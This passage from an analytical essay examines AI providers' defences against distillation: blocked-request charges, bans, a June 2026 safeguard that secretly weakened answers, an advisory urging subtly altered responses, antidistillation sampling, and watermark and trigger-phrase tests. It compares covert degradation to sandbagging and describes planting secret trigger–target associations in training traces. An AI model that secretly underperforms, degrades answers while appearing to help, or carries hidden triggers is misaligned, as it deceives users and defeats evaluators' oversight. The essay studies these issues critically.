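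The amounts are small for short prompts. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so if the benchmark group in case (b) sent 50,000 prompts of 400 tokens each and the classifier blocked all of them, the group would pay

50,000 × 400 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $200.

A blocked request costs more when the agent has a long history. One with 200,000 tokens of earlier conversation costs $2, before any discount for cached text.

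Anthropic charges for blocked requests in these categories to discourage people from repeatedly testing its safeguards, and it picked the categories because it measures few false positives in them. But as the first illustration shows, about half of the requests a classifier blocks can be innocent even when its false-positive rate is low, so many of the charges could still be for innocent requests.

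The charge alone is also a poor deterrent. At 400 tokens each, the 12,000 variations one harvester tried would cost $48 on Fable 5.1, and harvesters often pay with stolen cards. Anthropic also puts tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, which should deter harvesters more. But a university's account could look equally persistent if its software automatically resends failed requests.

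Anthropic would be fairer if it refunded the charge when a user successfully disputes a block. It could still charge people who send thousands of extraction attempts without making an honest researcher pay for its mistake.

### Checks on returned reasoning

Some defences affect honest researchers even when no classifier makes a mistake. According to weijinresearch, researchers had shown that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from commercial models. Anthropic's main countermeasure is preserved thinking, described earlier, in which Anthropic checks that a conversation is unchanged when a customer's software returns Claude's encrypted reasoning.

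This can break ordinary research software. Anthropic names three practices that may need adjustment: shortening a long conversation, inserting reminders for the model, and changing its tools partway through. An agent may do all three during one long coding task.

Anthropic recommends dropping the affected reasoning only as a stopgap, because it can make Claude produce significantly more output, which costs more. The better solution is to use Anthropic's own features for shortening conversations and changing tools, both still in beta. These features work for someone who just needs an agent to run, but not for a group that wants to test its own method of shortening conversations. That group has to give up the saved reasoning and then separate the effect of its method from the effect of losing the reasoning.

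On some models, the rule covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, so two laboratories could run the same code and only one would get an error. Fable 5.2 removes this inconsistency, but groups with older accounts now have to do the work they had avoided.

If a researcher deletes personal data from a saved conversation, Anthropic tells them to also remove all of Claude's reasoning after the point where the data first appeared. This is sensible because the reasoning might repeat the data, but a long-running experiment could lose most of its history.

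The check is more predictable than a classifier, though. A developer can find the lines of code that cause an error and fix them once, without guessing which wording a classifier will flag later.

### Closed accounts and appeals

A mistaken ban is far more serious than a mistaken refusal. Anthropic sometimes closes accounts within two hours, which limits what a harvester can collect but leaves little time to ask an unusual customer what they are doing. Outsiders can't judge these closures without knowing how many Anthropic later reversed.

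A wrongly banned group can't simply continue from a new account, because saved reasoning from several recent models is tied to the old account. Anthropic may also discard reasoning from an account that is no longer in good standing. The group would keep its visible transcripts, but Claude would have to resume the work without its earlier reasoning.

Since 20 October, organisations that provide Claude to many people have been able to tell Anthropic which end customer each request is for. If a university with a shared gateway does this, Anthropic can restrict one person instead of the whole university. The university can also look up who is restricted and sign up for automatic notices when a restriction starts or ends. This is an improvement, especially for students who would otherwise lose access because of someone in another department. It only works if the university identifies its users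 separately, which takes some programming and gives Anthropic more information about them.

Anthropic describes a modest recourse for users whose reasoning requests are blocked. They should first reword the prompt and, if Claude still declines, contact support with the request ID. The API's refusal names the category involved, so users at least know which classifier to dispute. Claude Code users have also filed public bug reports, which let others see whether they share the problem.

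These routes all depend on Anthropic reviewing its own decisions. They also work better for a developer with one persistent fault than for a researcher with 50 scattered flags in a benchmark of 50,000 questions. That researcher would probably drop the 50 questions, which biases the benchmark if the flagged questions differ from the rest.

### Why a provider accepts mistakes

Anthropic gives up revenue when it blocks distillers. At Fable 5.1's list prices, each trillion tokens of blocked traffic would bring in $10 million if it were all input and $50 million if it were all output, though cheaper models and cached text would lower these figures. Mistaken blocks also lose revenue, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to reduce them. Charging for blocked requests slightly weakens that reason.

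The biology filter is the best example of a provider deliberately accepting false positives. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it knew its broad launch filter would block many harmless questions. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months, even for people working on other subjects.

Anthropic says the classifier blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. After the August update, people could ask about their lab results or biology homework with far fewer interruptions.

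This is a reasonable way to release a model if the company does later narrow the safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" and hoped the company would tune them over time. The biology update came about two months after the launch, too late to help a biologist with a grant deadline in July.

The argument for a wide safety margin is weaker for frontier model development. A missed request about a pathogen could contribute to a catastrophe, while one about a data pipeline usually gives a laboratory one more useful answer, which it might get from another provider or from an open model a few months later. Many such answers could add up to a real advantage, but the provider will then also have many chances to notice the scale of the laboratory's project. A classifier for this subject can therefore let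 doubtful single requests through.

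## Whether a safeguard may weaken answers without telling the user

Everyone affected by the mistaken flags described so far could at least see them. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model with a safeguard that gave no sign when it took effect. The company ended the secrecy by the end of the next day.

### The June 2026 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The launch post said the model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Flagged requests would go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised that users would know each time this happened.

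The 319-page system card disclosed a fourth safeguard, for frontier model development, on page 13. According to the original wording, quoted in Willison (2026), this safeguard "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would answer the request itself instead of handing it to another model, but the safeguard would weaken the answer "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Prompt modification changes the instructions that the model receives along with the user's request. Steering vectors change the model's internal activity as it writes. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which a provider can switch on for only some requests.

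Anthropic didn't say how much worse the answers would be. "Limit effectiveness" could mean a less thorough answer or one with a bug in it. Critics called the policy sabotage, but the system card never said that Claude would insert errors.

The card expected the affected requests, about 0.03% of traffic, to be "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". That concentration makes the small total less reassuring. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and received all the weakened answers, the share of their requests affected would be at least

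0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%.

They were probably heavier users than average. If they sent ten times as much as a typical organisation, the share would fall to about 3%, which is still a lot for a group running experiments.

Objections began within hours. Goldman notes that they came from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic as well as from open-source researchers. Some customers were already suspicious, because earlier in the year Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code in ways that developers said made it worse. Late on Wednesday, according to Understanding AI, Anthropic apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It said flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal.

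Press accounts often confused this safeguard with the one against distillation, which the system card lists among the visible safeguards. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* made two other mistakes. It reported that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model, but Anthropic did roughly that only after the reversal, and did it openly. It also reported that the documentation didn't disclose the restriction. The launch post did omit it, but other documentation disclosed it.

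Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced an intervention of this kind, though it may have used others earlier without announcing them. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of Claude Code's source code, which revealed that Anthropic's API silently added made-up tool definitions to the instructions in some sessions to defend against distillation. The hidden measure that caused the outcry in June was not aimed at distillation.

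### The case for hiding it

Willison quotes Anthropic as saying it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one. If users are notified when the safeguard acts, they can tell whether a particular wording got through. Automated jailbreaking methods use this feedback to try many variations and build on the most successful ones. To withstand them, a provider has to flag a wide range of requests near the forbidden subject, including those from honest researchers. Without a notice, a user who gets a mediocre answer can't be sure whether the safeguard caused it. This makes the search much harder, so the provider can flag fewer requests.

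If this is right, hiding the safeguard spares most of the researchers whom a visible one would wrongly affect, a benefit the critics largely overlooked. But it also makes each mistake more harmful. Suppose a hidden classifier wrongly weakens 1 research request in 10,000 and a visible one wrongly diverts 10. The hidden classifier is better only if an unnoticed mistake does less than ten times the damage of a noticed one. A researcher who sees a notice loses a few minutes rewording the request or trying another model, while one who doesn't may spend a week training a model on badly filtered data.

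The secrecy is also most likely to fool the wrong people. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that Chinese companies already run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". A laboratory with a team measuring answer quality has a fair chance of noticing weakened answers, while a graduate student has almost none. A defender of the policy could reply that nobody outside Anthropic had seen Fable 5 do frontier development at full strength, so even a large laboratory had nothing to compare it with. That is a reasonable point about the first few weeks after a release, but it gets weaker as other companies' models catch up.

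It is also odd that Anthropic hid this safeguard and not the ones for biology and cybersecurity, where a successful jailbreak could do far more harm. If secrecy makes a safeguard much harder to beat, it would seem more useful there. Anthropic probably hid this one to save time. It said that it wanted to release the model quickly, and a narrow hidden filter was quicker to build than a robust visible one. Yet it promised the visible version within the week, accepting more false positives. Since then, few machine-learning researchers have complained publicly about mistaken flags, which is weak evidence that the extra false positives were tolerable.

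### The case against

Users can't report a mistake they don't know about. Anthropic would have had to find all of the hidden safeguard's mistakes itself, even if there were few, by reviewing flagged requests and guessing what each person was doing. People could complain about Fable 5's biology filter only because they saw the notices.

For the same reason, a provider can extend a hidden safeguard without anyone outside noticing. If Anthropic had extended its safeguard from pretraining pipelines to fine-tuning, users might have thought an update had made Claude a little worse at ML. A well-meaning engineer who lowers a threshold to catch one troublesome laboratory will hear nothing from the fifty university groups also caught, and may well conclude that the change went smoothly.

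Benchmarks suffer in a way that is hard to detect afterwards. Suppose a model normally solves 60% of a 500-question test of AI research skills, and a hidden safeguard affects a tenth of the questions and lowers success on those to 40%. The measured score is

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%.

The standard error of a score near 60% on 500 questions is about 2.2 points, so evaluators would have no reason to suspect anything from a two-point drop, even though it can easily change a model's place in a ranking. Visible fallback is also a nuisance for evaluators, as the Fable 5 benchmarks showed, but they can check the logs to see which model answered each question.

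A hidden safeguard can also distort experiments that use Claude as a tool. If a group asks Claude to implement two training methods and the safeguard weakens only one implementation, the group may mistake the safeguard's effect for a difference between the methods and publish it as a finding.

The damage also reaches answers that the safeguard never touched. Suppose it weakens 1% of a researcher's requests, that half of the weakened answers are noticeably poor, and that 5% of ordinary answers are poor anyway. Then the share of poor answers that are poor on purpose is

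(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9%.

Roughly one bad answer in eleven would be deliberate, and the researcher couldn't tell which, so they could no longer assume that a bad answer was the model's mistake. Engadget reports that researchers also worried they had spent money on a model that wasn't doing what they expected.

Nathan Lambert, quoted in Understanding AI, called a model "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less capable without telling him. Safety researchers call it sandbagging when a model underperforms on purpose while appearing to try. They worry that a model that hides its abilities could pass a safety test it should fail, and some of them work on ways to detect this. From the outside, Fable 5 with the hidden safeguard on would have looked the same as a sandbagging model.

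The comparison has limits, because in the feared case the model has a goal of its own and hides it from everyone, including its developer. Here the developer made the decision and published it, and outsiders promptly held the company responsible. In calling the model "misaligned", Lambert also assumes that a model should serve its user, but every provider limits what users can get. A refusal is one of those limits, and few people call it misalignment. Weakening answers without telling the user is objectionable because it involves pretending to help.

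The difference in motive hardly matters to an outside evaluator, though. If Fable 5 does badly on a test of AI research ability, the model may be weak, it may be sandbagging, or Anthropic may have weakened its answers. The transcript looks the same in each case, so hidden safeguards would make real sandbagging harder to find.

The disclosure in the system card may not make up for this. Most people think it's acceptable for patients in a blinded drug trial not to know whether they are getting the placebo, because the patients agreed to this beforehand. But few Fable 5 customers had read page 13 of the system card, and those who had could opt out only by using something else.

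### Altered answers for suspected harvesters

Three months later, in a joint advisory of September 2026, three US agencies recommended a similar measure for a different target. The second of the advisory's three immediate actions is to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts", so that harvesting is less worthwhile.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the suggested alterations to answers: shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. A provider can also switch the account to a weaker model. The agencies say the provider shouldn't tell the account holder, because a harvester who knew would find a way around the safeguard, but that it should inform AI safety researchers and third-party evaluators.

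According to 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 미 정부 사이버보안 권고문이 의미하는 것*, a column in ZDNet Korea, the agencies suggest varying the alteration from one request to the next so that a harvester's quality checks don't detect it. They also worry that a harvester who learned of the switch would know when to undo its training.

This seems different in kind from what Anthropic did in June, at least in what the target is owed. The people behind the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February had lied about who they were to get a service it had refused to sell them. It is hard to see why they should be entitled to notice. A researcher with an honest account has paid for a named model and reasonably expects to get it. The evidence also differs, since it consists of shared payments and false identities, whereas the June safeguard relied on the subject of a request.

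Secretly weakening answers also has an advantage over a ban. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba moved to a second. Operators who don't know they have been detected might keep paying for poor data for weeks and then waste expensive chip time training on it.

But not all of a network's traffic is harvesting. Resellers mix harvesting with unrelated customers' requests, and Moonshot relayed its own customers' questions to Claude. Some of the altered answers would therefore reach people who have no part in distillation and may not know they are using Claude. A shallower answer to a medical question might harm them, while a different but correct explanation would not, so the agencies' milder alterations are much easier to defend than switching to a weaker model.

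The larger difficulty is that a provider acts on suspicion. The executive summary applies the recommendation to "suspected" attempts, whereas *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the target as "high-confidence malicious" requests, a much higher threshold. The provider decides how much confidence is enough, although by 안's account the agencies accept that it should first compare activity across several sources so that degrading answers does little harm to normal users.

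안 points out that the warning signs also describe ordinary business use. A company that runs its batch jobs overnight sends requests around the clock, and one that reuses cached prompts to save money is following the providers' own advice. If a provider wrongly suspects such a company, the company sees only slightly worse answers, which could equally result from a model update or a change in its own wording. 안 discloses that he is MiniMax's partner in Korea, and MiniMax is one of the six companies the agencies accuse. His argument doesn't depend on that, and SecureWorld similarly argues that any heavy user might reasonably wonder whether their own answers are being weakened, now that the recommendation is public.

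The exception for safety researchers and evaluators helps only those the provider has heard of. A well-known testing organisation would get a notice, but the university group in case (b) probably wouldn't.

The moral difference between a network and a researcher is real, but a provider can rely on it only after establishing that it is dealing with a network, and by then it could close the accounts. Secretly altering answers is justified only if it adds something to a ban, and nobody has published evidence that it does. The large drop in harvesting that Anthropic reported in October came with measures such as blocked requests and closed accounts. A customer mistakenly affected by one of these measures can tell that something has happened and complain.

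### Antidistillation sampling

A provider could alter everyone's answers instead of deciding whom to suspect. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such defence, which Libon and colleagues later tested.

At most points in a text, several next tokens would do, and the method favours those that would hurt a student's training. Since the provider doesn't know which student a harvester will train, it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, the proxy. Let ℓ be the proxy's loss on some task the provider wants to protect, such as school mathematics, with a higher loss meaning worse performance. The harm from a token x is the change in that loss after one small training step on x:

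harm(x) = ℓ(proxy after training on x) − ℓ(proxy before).

The teacher then picks its next token with probability proportional to

exp( log p(x) ÷ τ + λ × harm(x) ),

where p(x) is the teacher's normal probability for the token and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. λ sets the strength of the defence. At zero the teacher writes as usual, and as λ rises it gives up more of its own judgement to spoil the student's training.

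Calculated directly, this would be hopelessly slow, because it needs a separate training step and a separate test for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a word. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They work out once which small change to the proxy's weights would raise its loss fastest, and save a second copy of the proxy with a little of that change applied. For small steps, the harm from a token is proportional to how much more probable the damaged copy considers it:

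harm(x) ≈ [log p(x, damaged proxy) − log p(x, proxy)] ÷ ε,

where ε is the size of the change. (The ≈ leaves out a constant that λ can absorb.) The intuition is that if a worse version of the proxy likes a token more, then training on that token pushes the proxy towards being worse. The provider has to run two small models alongside the teacher, which costs something but is feasible.

Savani and colleagues tested this with a Qwen proxy and a Llama student. The student did worse even though the two models came from different families, so the provider doesn't have to guess the student's design exactly. For comparison, they also spoiled the teacher's text by raising the temperature. To push the student's accuracy below its level before distillation, they had to raise the temperature until the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%, whereas antidistillation sampling did the same with the teacher still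 at 70%.

That is much better than adding randomness, but the loss of accuracy is still large for a product. As noted earlier, cutting the student's accuracy by about 40% lowers the teacher's own by about 20%. An assistant that normally solves 90 problems in 100 would solve a fifth fewer, or 72, and its failures would rise from 10 to 28. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) say that even a 10% loss would probably be too much to deploy. They also find that at the milder settings, the harm to the student largely disappears after further training.

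Readers would also notice problems that accuracy scores don't capture. Savani and colleagues print some of the teacher's solutions. At a setting where the teacher scored 82%, a solution about saving up for a wallet is readable, apart from a subtraction slip that the teacher corrects and a stray "beverage" before the answer. At 71%, the solution to a problem about a painter's sales begins by repeating the word "fiber" several times. The teacher then writes that it can't help with painting charges because its main role is to provide XML-RPC requests (a way for programs to call each other), and goes on to solve the problem correctly. At 28%, most of the solution is gibberish, but the final answer is correct. All three would get full marks on a benchmark that checks only final answers.

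The method treats customers better than the June safeguard in one clear way, because a provider could announce it and everyone would get the same product. Benchmark scores would describe the assistant that people use, and nobody would have to wonder whether the provider had singled them out. But all honest customers would get less accurate answers because of a few harvesters, and some would be harmed much more seriously. The document-conversion team in case (c) would be training on text designed to spoil training, even if it had permission. The safety group in case (d) couldn't tell whether its student's traits came from the teacher or from the poison.

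A provider could exempt those groups by setting λ to zero for them, or spare nearly everyone by raising it only for accounts it suspects. Either way, it would be classifying people again. If it didn't disclose the setting, an honest customer whose answers were weakened would not know why the answer to a question about paintings mentioned fiber so much.

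## Marking outputs and testing released models for distillation

Antidistillation sampling makes everyone's answers worse to disrupt the training of models on harvested answers. A provider could instead leave its answers alone, let researchers use them freely, and examine the models that other companies release. It would act only when a competing model showed signs of having been trained on the assistant's answers.

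Marking outputs and testing released models avoids the guesswork of judging requests. It could also catch companies that traffic analysis misses, such as SenseTime, because a model trained on bought transcripts may still carry signs of Claude. An independent auditor could repeat the test on an open-weight model, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly asked the public to trust their attributions.

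### Testing a model without a mark

The most direct method compares the suspect model with models whose training the auditor knows. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained the suspect independently of the teacher, and the alternative is that the developer distilled it from the teacher.

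Even an independent model will resemble the teacher somewhat, so the auditor has to find out how much resemblance is normal. To do this, the auditor trains two groups of "shadow models" from the same base model and on the same questions. One group is trained to reproduce the teacher's written reasoning, and the other is trained on reference answers that include none of the teacher's text.

The auditor then measures how well each model predicts the teacher's reasoning. For a question whose reasoning has L tokens, the score is the average log-probability that the model gives them:

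g = (1/L) × Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens).

A distilled model usually scores higher, but an easy question gives every model a high score. The auditor corrects for this by fitting one bell curve to the distilled shadows' scores on each question and another to the independent shadows' scores. The evidence from question i is

λᵢ = log (height of the distilled curve at g ÷ height of the independent curve at g),

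and adding up λᵢ over all the questions gives the model's total, Λ. The p-value comes from ranking the suspect among the M independent shadows:

p = (1 + number of independent shadows whose Λ is at least the suspect's) ÷ (M + 1).

With 50 independent shadows, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

Chen and Du used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher, built every suspect on Llama-3.2-3B, and tested the suspects on 500 questions. A single question barely distinguished distilled suspects from independent ones, but the total across all 500 separated them perfectly. At a significance level of 0.02, the test therefore caught every distilled suspect and flagged no independent one.

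These conditions are very different from those at the frontier. The experiment needed 100 shadow models, and a p-value of 0.001 would take at least 999 independent ones. Training that many is feasible with a 3-billion-parameter model but prohibitively expensive with a frontier model. Chen and Du also assume that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure as the auditor, and that the audit questions come from the suspect's own training data. They suggest that the provider could find those questions in its logs, but to do that it must already have identified the harvester's accounts, which is the hard part of detecting harvesting in traffic.

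The choice of independent models is another weakness. They were trained on reference answers, but an honest developer in 2026 may well train on reasoning from another model. The experiment doesn't show whether the test could distinguish a model trained that way from one distilled from the teacher in question.

In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare several possible teachers and use an earlier version of the suspect model in place of the shadow models. If the newer version assigns a much higher likelihood to one candidate's answers than the older version did, and the increase is smaller for the other candidates' answers, that one candidate is probably the teacher. They trained 24 students, kept the 19 that improved, and identified the right teacher from four candidates almost every time. Without the earlier version, the same likelihood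 measure never picked the right teacher for students of two of the three models.

This requires far fewer resources, but the auditor needs the suspect's token probabilities and an earlier version that hasn't learned from the same teacher. The method also assumes a single teacher, but Zhipu, for example, drew on both Claude and another American laboratory's model in one campaign. Rawat and colleagues had trouble finding clean test cases because so many current models may already have learned from one another.

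### The watermark Claude already has

A provider can get stronger evidence by marking its outputs in advance, as Anthropic already does. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude often has several equally good choices for the next word, and a random number normally determines which one it uses. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Readers can't see any difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

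Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support a watermark, on every platform and in every country where Anthropic offers them. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act and gives no indication of using it to look for distillation. The company found no effect on the quality of answers.

Such a mark can pass to a student model. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a weak version of the watermark. They call text that leaves this kind of trace "radioactive". The watermark needn't make the text less useful to honest distillers. In *TextSeal* (2026), which describes a watermark from Meta, students of a watermarked teacher improved at school mathematics about as much as students of an unmarked one.

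The trace is weak, though, and an auditor who can only read the suspect model's answers may miss it. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) found that the student's weights are a better place to look. Compared with training on unmarked text, training on marked text also pushed the weights slightly in a direction that depended on the key. They call the region where students trained on marked text end up a watermark basin.

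Their test estimates that direction without access to the suspect model's weights. It feeds the suspect's answers to a small probe model and calculates how the probe's weights would have to change to make those answers more likely. It does the same with the teacher's answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that the provider never used. After removing the changes that unmarked models have in common, it ranks the keys by how closely the direction each produces matches the suspect's. If the real key ranks first, p = 1/1,000. For an unrelated model, the real key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy, so the false-positive rate is known in advance.

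Chang and colleagues distilled a 14-billion-parameter teacher into 1,200 students of 24 designs, with up to 8.2 billion parameters each. They trained each student on 1,900 mathematical reasoning traces. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. Most of the students it missed had failed to learn the mathematics. The best earlier test of this kind detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

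Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. In a smaller experiment with SynthID, the new test detected between 78% and 100% of student models at the same false-positive rate. That is encouraging for Anthropic, but the largest harvesting campaigns targeted coding ability, and code carries less of the watermark because it has fewer interchangeable words. Chang and colleagues trained their students only on mathematics, so it is unknown how well the test detects models distilled for coding.

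### Stronger marks and their effects on users

Other marks are designed from the start to pass into a student. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, start from an older watermark that uses a key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before each word and makes every green token more likely. Their method concentrates on the green tokens that a student is most likely to absorb. It estimates these with a small proxy model, as antidistillation sampling does, and adjusts each token x by an amount proportional to

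q(x) × (G(x) − L).

Here q(x) is the proxy's probability for token x, G(x) is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and L is the proxy's total probability for green tokens. Plausible green tokens get the largest increase.

To test a suspect, the provider gives it n pieces of text to continue and counts the share g of green tokens that follow. An unrelated model should produce about half, so a conservative p-value is

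p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²).

If 52% of 10,000 continuations were green, for example, p would be about 0.0003.

The experiments used a teacher with 7 billion parameters and students with 3 billion. At the same teacher accuracy on school mathematics, the new method reduced the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. In a harder test, where the student's design differed from the proxy's and the auditor could read only the student's text, the new method detected 55% of students with no false positives, while the older watermark detected 24%.

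However, the teacher solved only 67% of the problems at that setting. Without the mark, the same model solved 89% in a similar experiment in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), so the mark probably lowers accuracy by around 20 points. Xu and colleagues accept that providers won't want this loss of accuracy in everyday use. They suggest marking only the answers sent to suspected harvesters, but the provider would then again be judging traffic and secretly weakening answers.

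Ma and colleagues avoid this loss by having a second language model rewrite the teacher's reasoning before anyone sees it. In one version, the rewritten reasoning still reaches the right answer but is bad to learn from. Training on it reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on two mathematics benchmarks. The teacher's accuracy rose because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes, but the rewriter had 120 billion parameters and the teacher had 7 billion. A frontier provider doesn't have a much stronger model to correct its best one, so it shouldn't expect the same improvement.

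The other version leaves the reasoning useful and adds a secret association, of the form "trigger = target", to 10% of the traces. The provider later gives the suspect the trigger and sees whether it produces the target. Ma and colleagues caught these shares of their distilled students:

| Student | After 5 queries | After 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 100% | 100% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55% | 99% |
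| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 98% | 100% |

The test almost never flagged a model that hadn't learned from the teacher. It is also easy to explain to a court, since a model that completes an arbitrary secret phrase must have got it from somewhere. Users who read only final answers or summaries might never notice the additions. Those who read the full reasoning would sometimes find an irrelevant statement, and with the first version, the provider would also have deliberately made that reasoning less instructive.

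A provider can also use a conversational habit as a mark. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) instructed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to end its answers with a follow-up question, which it did in 91% of them. They then trained 63 small student models from three families under various conditions. Students of this teacher asked follow-up questions at 88.9%, 80.9% and 45.2% of the teacher's rate, depending on the family. Even when only about a fifth of the training answers had the mark, students asked follow-up questions in 16 to 32% of their answers, compared with under 2% for students of an unmarked teacher.

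In a study with 20 participants, average ratings of conversations marked with follow-up questions stayed within 0.22 points of the unmarked ones on a five-point scale. That suggests people don't mind the questions much, though the group was small. The habit is less convincing as evidence of copying, because many commercial assistants already ask follow-up questions. Yang and colleagues started with models that had no chat training and almost never asked them. A provider would need a more unusual habit, which users would be more likely to notice.

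All of these marks depend on the student learning from the teacher's text, so they miss a student that learns only from the teacher's grades. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the grades. The grader secretly favours one of two equally valid approaches, such as two programming strategies. If an answer is good enough, the grader adds 5% of the scale to its score when it uses the favoured approach and subtracts 5% when it uses the other. Over many rounds of training, the student comes to prefer the favoured approach. A test for this preference flagged all eight marked students and none of 40 unmarked models, and the students' accuracy hardly changed.

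This mark could help with a case like Zhipu's, in which Claude mostly graded another model's answers. But researchers also use assistants as graders, and an undisclosed preference could make two equally good answers score a tenth of the scale apart. A group comparing two models could easily publish that difference as a result. This seems the worst of these marks for honest research, unless the provider can switch it off for evaluations.

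Rewording the collected text or training the student further can weaken some marks. A mark that is no longer visible in a model's answers may still be detectable in its weights. Failing to find a mark is therefore weak evidence that a model was not trained on marked outputs, particularly when the auditor has only the model's answers.

### Innocent models that test positive

Tests can produce statistical false positives. Some watermarks favour words that any fluent model would choose, so an innocent model can appear to have learned the mark. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), the test for one such design, WaterMax, gave an innocent model a p-value of one in a million. The tests for two other designs gave 0.93 and 0.76, which are correct negative results. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) found that a test meant to flag 1% of innocent models flagged slightly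 more when those models were students of an unmarked teacher, and it recommends including such students when setting the threshold. The decoy keys in Watermark Basins protect well against this kind of error.

The threshold matters more when a provider tests many models. Suppose it tests 1,000 released models, 20 of which learned from its assistant. A test that detects 79% of those 20, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would flag about 16 of them and about one other model. A test that detects all 20, with a false-positive rate of 2%, would also flag about 20 other models, so about half of its positive results would be wrong.

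A more serious problem is that even a test that works perfectly can implicate a developer who did nothing wrong. The public web already contains a lot of text written by assistants, and now that Claude's text carries a watermark worldwide, more and more of what developers collect from the web will carry it. The null hypothesis in Watermark Basins is that the suspect model's answers contain no information about the key. Rejecting it establishes that the model learned from marked text, but not how the developer got that text.

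In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, the test did no better than chance when marked traces made up 10% or less of the training examples. A developer whose web data includes a little of Claude's writing is therefore probably safe from a false accusation for now, but a more sensitive test would put more innocent developers at risk.

Developers can also train on a public dataset of Claude's answers, or on the outputs of an open model that somebody else distilled from Claude. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that identifies a customer, so it can't show who collected the text. Giving each customer a different key would help, but Anthropic would then be tracking its customers' writing, which it has promised users the watermark doesn't do.

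### Acting after release

Even a correct test result comes only after the model has been released. A provider worried about unfair competition may still get compensation or persuade a government to impose sanctions. But a test does little about copies that lack safeguards once people have downloaded the weights. The prospect of a test might deter a company that sells to American customers and cares about its reputation, but it is less likely to deter one that already accepts the risk of sanctions.

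The provider also needs access to the suspected model. Anyone can test an open-weight model, and the Watermark Basins test needs only about a million tokens of answers, which a provider could also collect through a rival's API. But the rival can close the provider's account, and the provider can't test a model that a company uses only internally. Enforcement after release would therefore mostly affect developers who publish their weights, including the academic and non-profit groups this approach is supposed to spare.

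The auditor also has to test the model on material similar to its training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Chang and colleagues detected every student model in one set trained on mathematics when they tested on similar mathematics, but only 5% when they tested on code. A provider can narrow down what to test if its traffic records show which skill a harvester wanted, so testing works better alongside ordinary account monitoring than as a replacement for it.

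Such tests also can't detect engineering help that leaves none of Claude's text in the training data, so people who want to restrict help with frontier model development would still need another way to do it.

### The document converter and the safety experiment

Testing the finished model poses no risk to the student in case (a), whose model contains none of the assistant's text, or to the benchmark group in case (b), which trains no model. The rival's model in case (e) would probably test positive unless the rival had weakened the mark.

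The document-conversion team's model in case (c) would also test positive on a sensitive enough test, because it learned from an assistant's transcripts. An ordinary watermark might be faint, since an accurate transcript leaves the assistant little choice of words. But the provider would learn nothing from a positive result that the team hadn't already published. The second version of the converter was also trained using tests built from Claude's work. That part of the training would leave no text watermark, although Claude's contribution was substantial.

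The safety group in case (d) trains a small model directly on the assistant's transcripts, so if it releases the model for others to study, the model should test clearly positive for the provider's marks. The marks could also interfere with the group's research. If the provider had taught the assistant to ask follow-up questions as a mark, the group might report this habit as a trait that passes naturally from teacher to student. To avoid this mistake, the group would need to know which marks the provider uses or get transcripts without them.

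Even a perfect test can therefore give the same correct result for the converter, the safety experiment and the rival's model, so the provider still needs a rule for which uses it permits. Without one, it might threaten a university over a small research model, and the wrong rule would lead it to do so consistently. Anthropic's current guidance could have that effect, because it probably allows the converter and forbids the safety group's model.

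## Safety research and access for verified researchers

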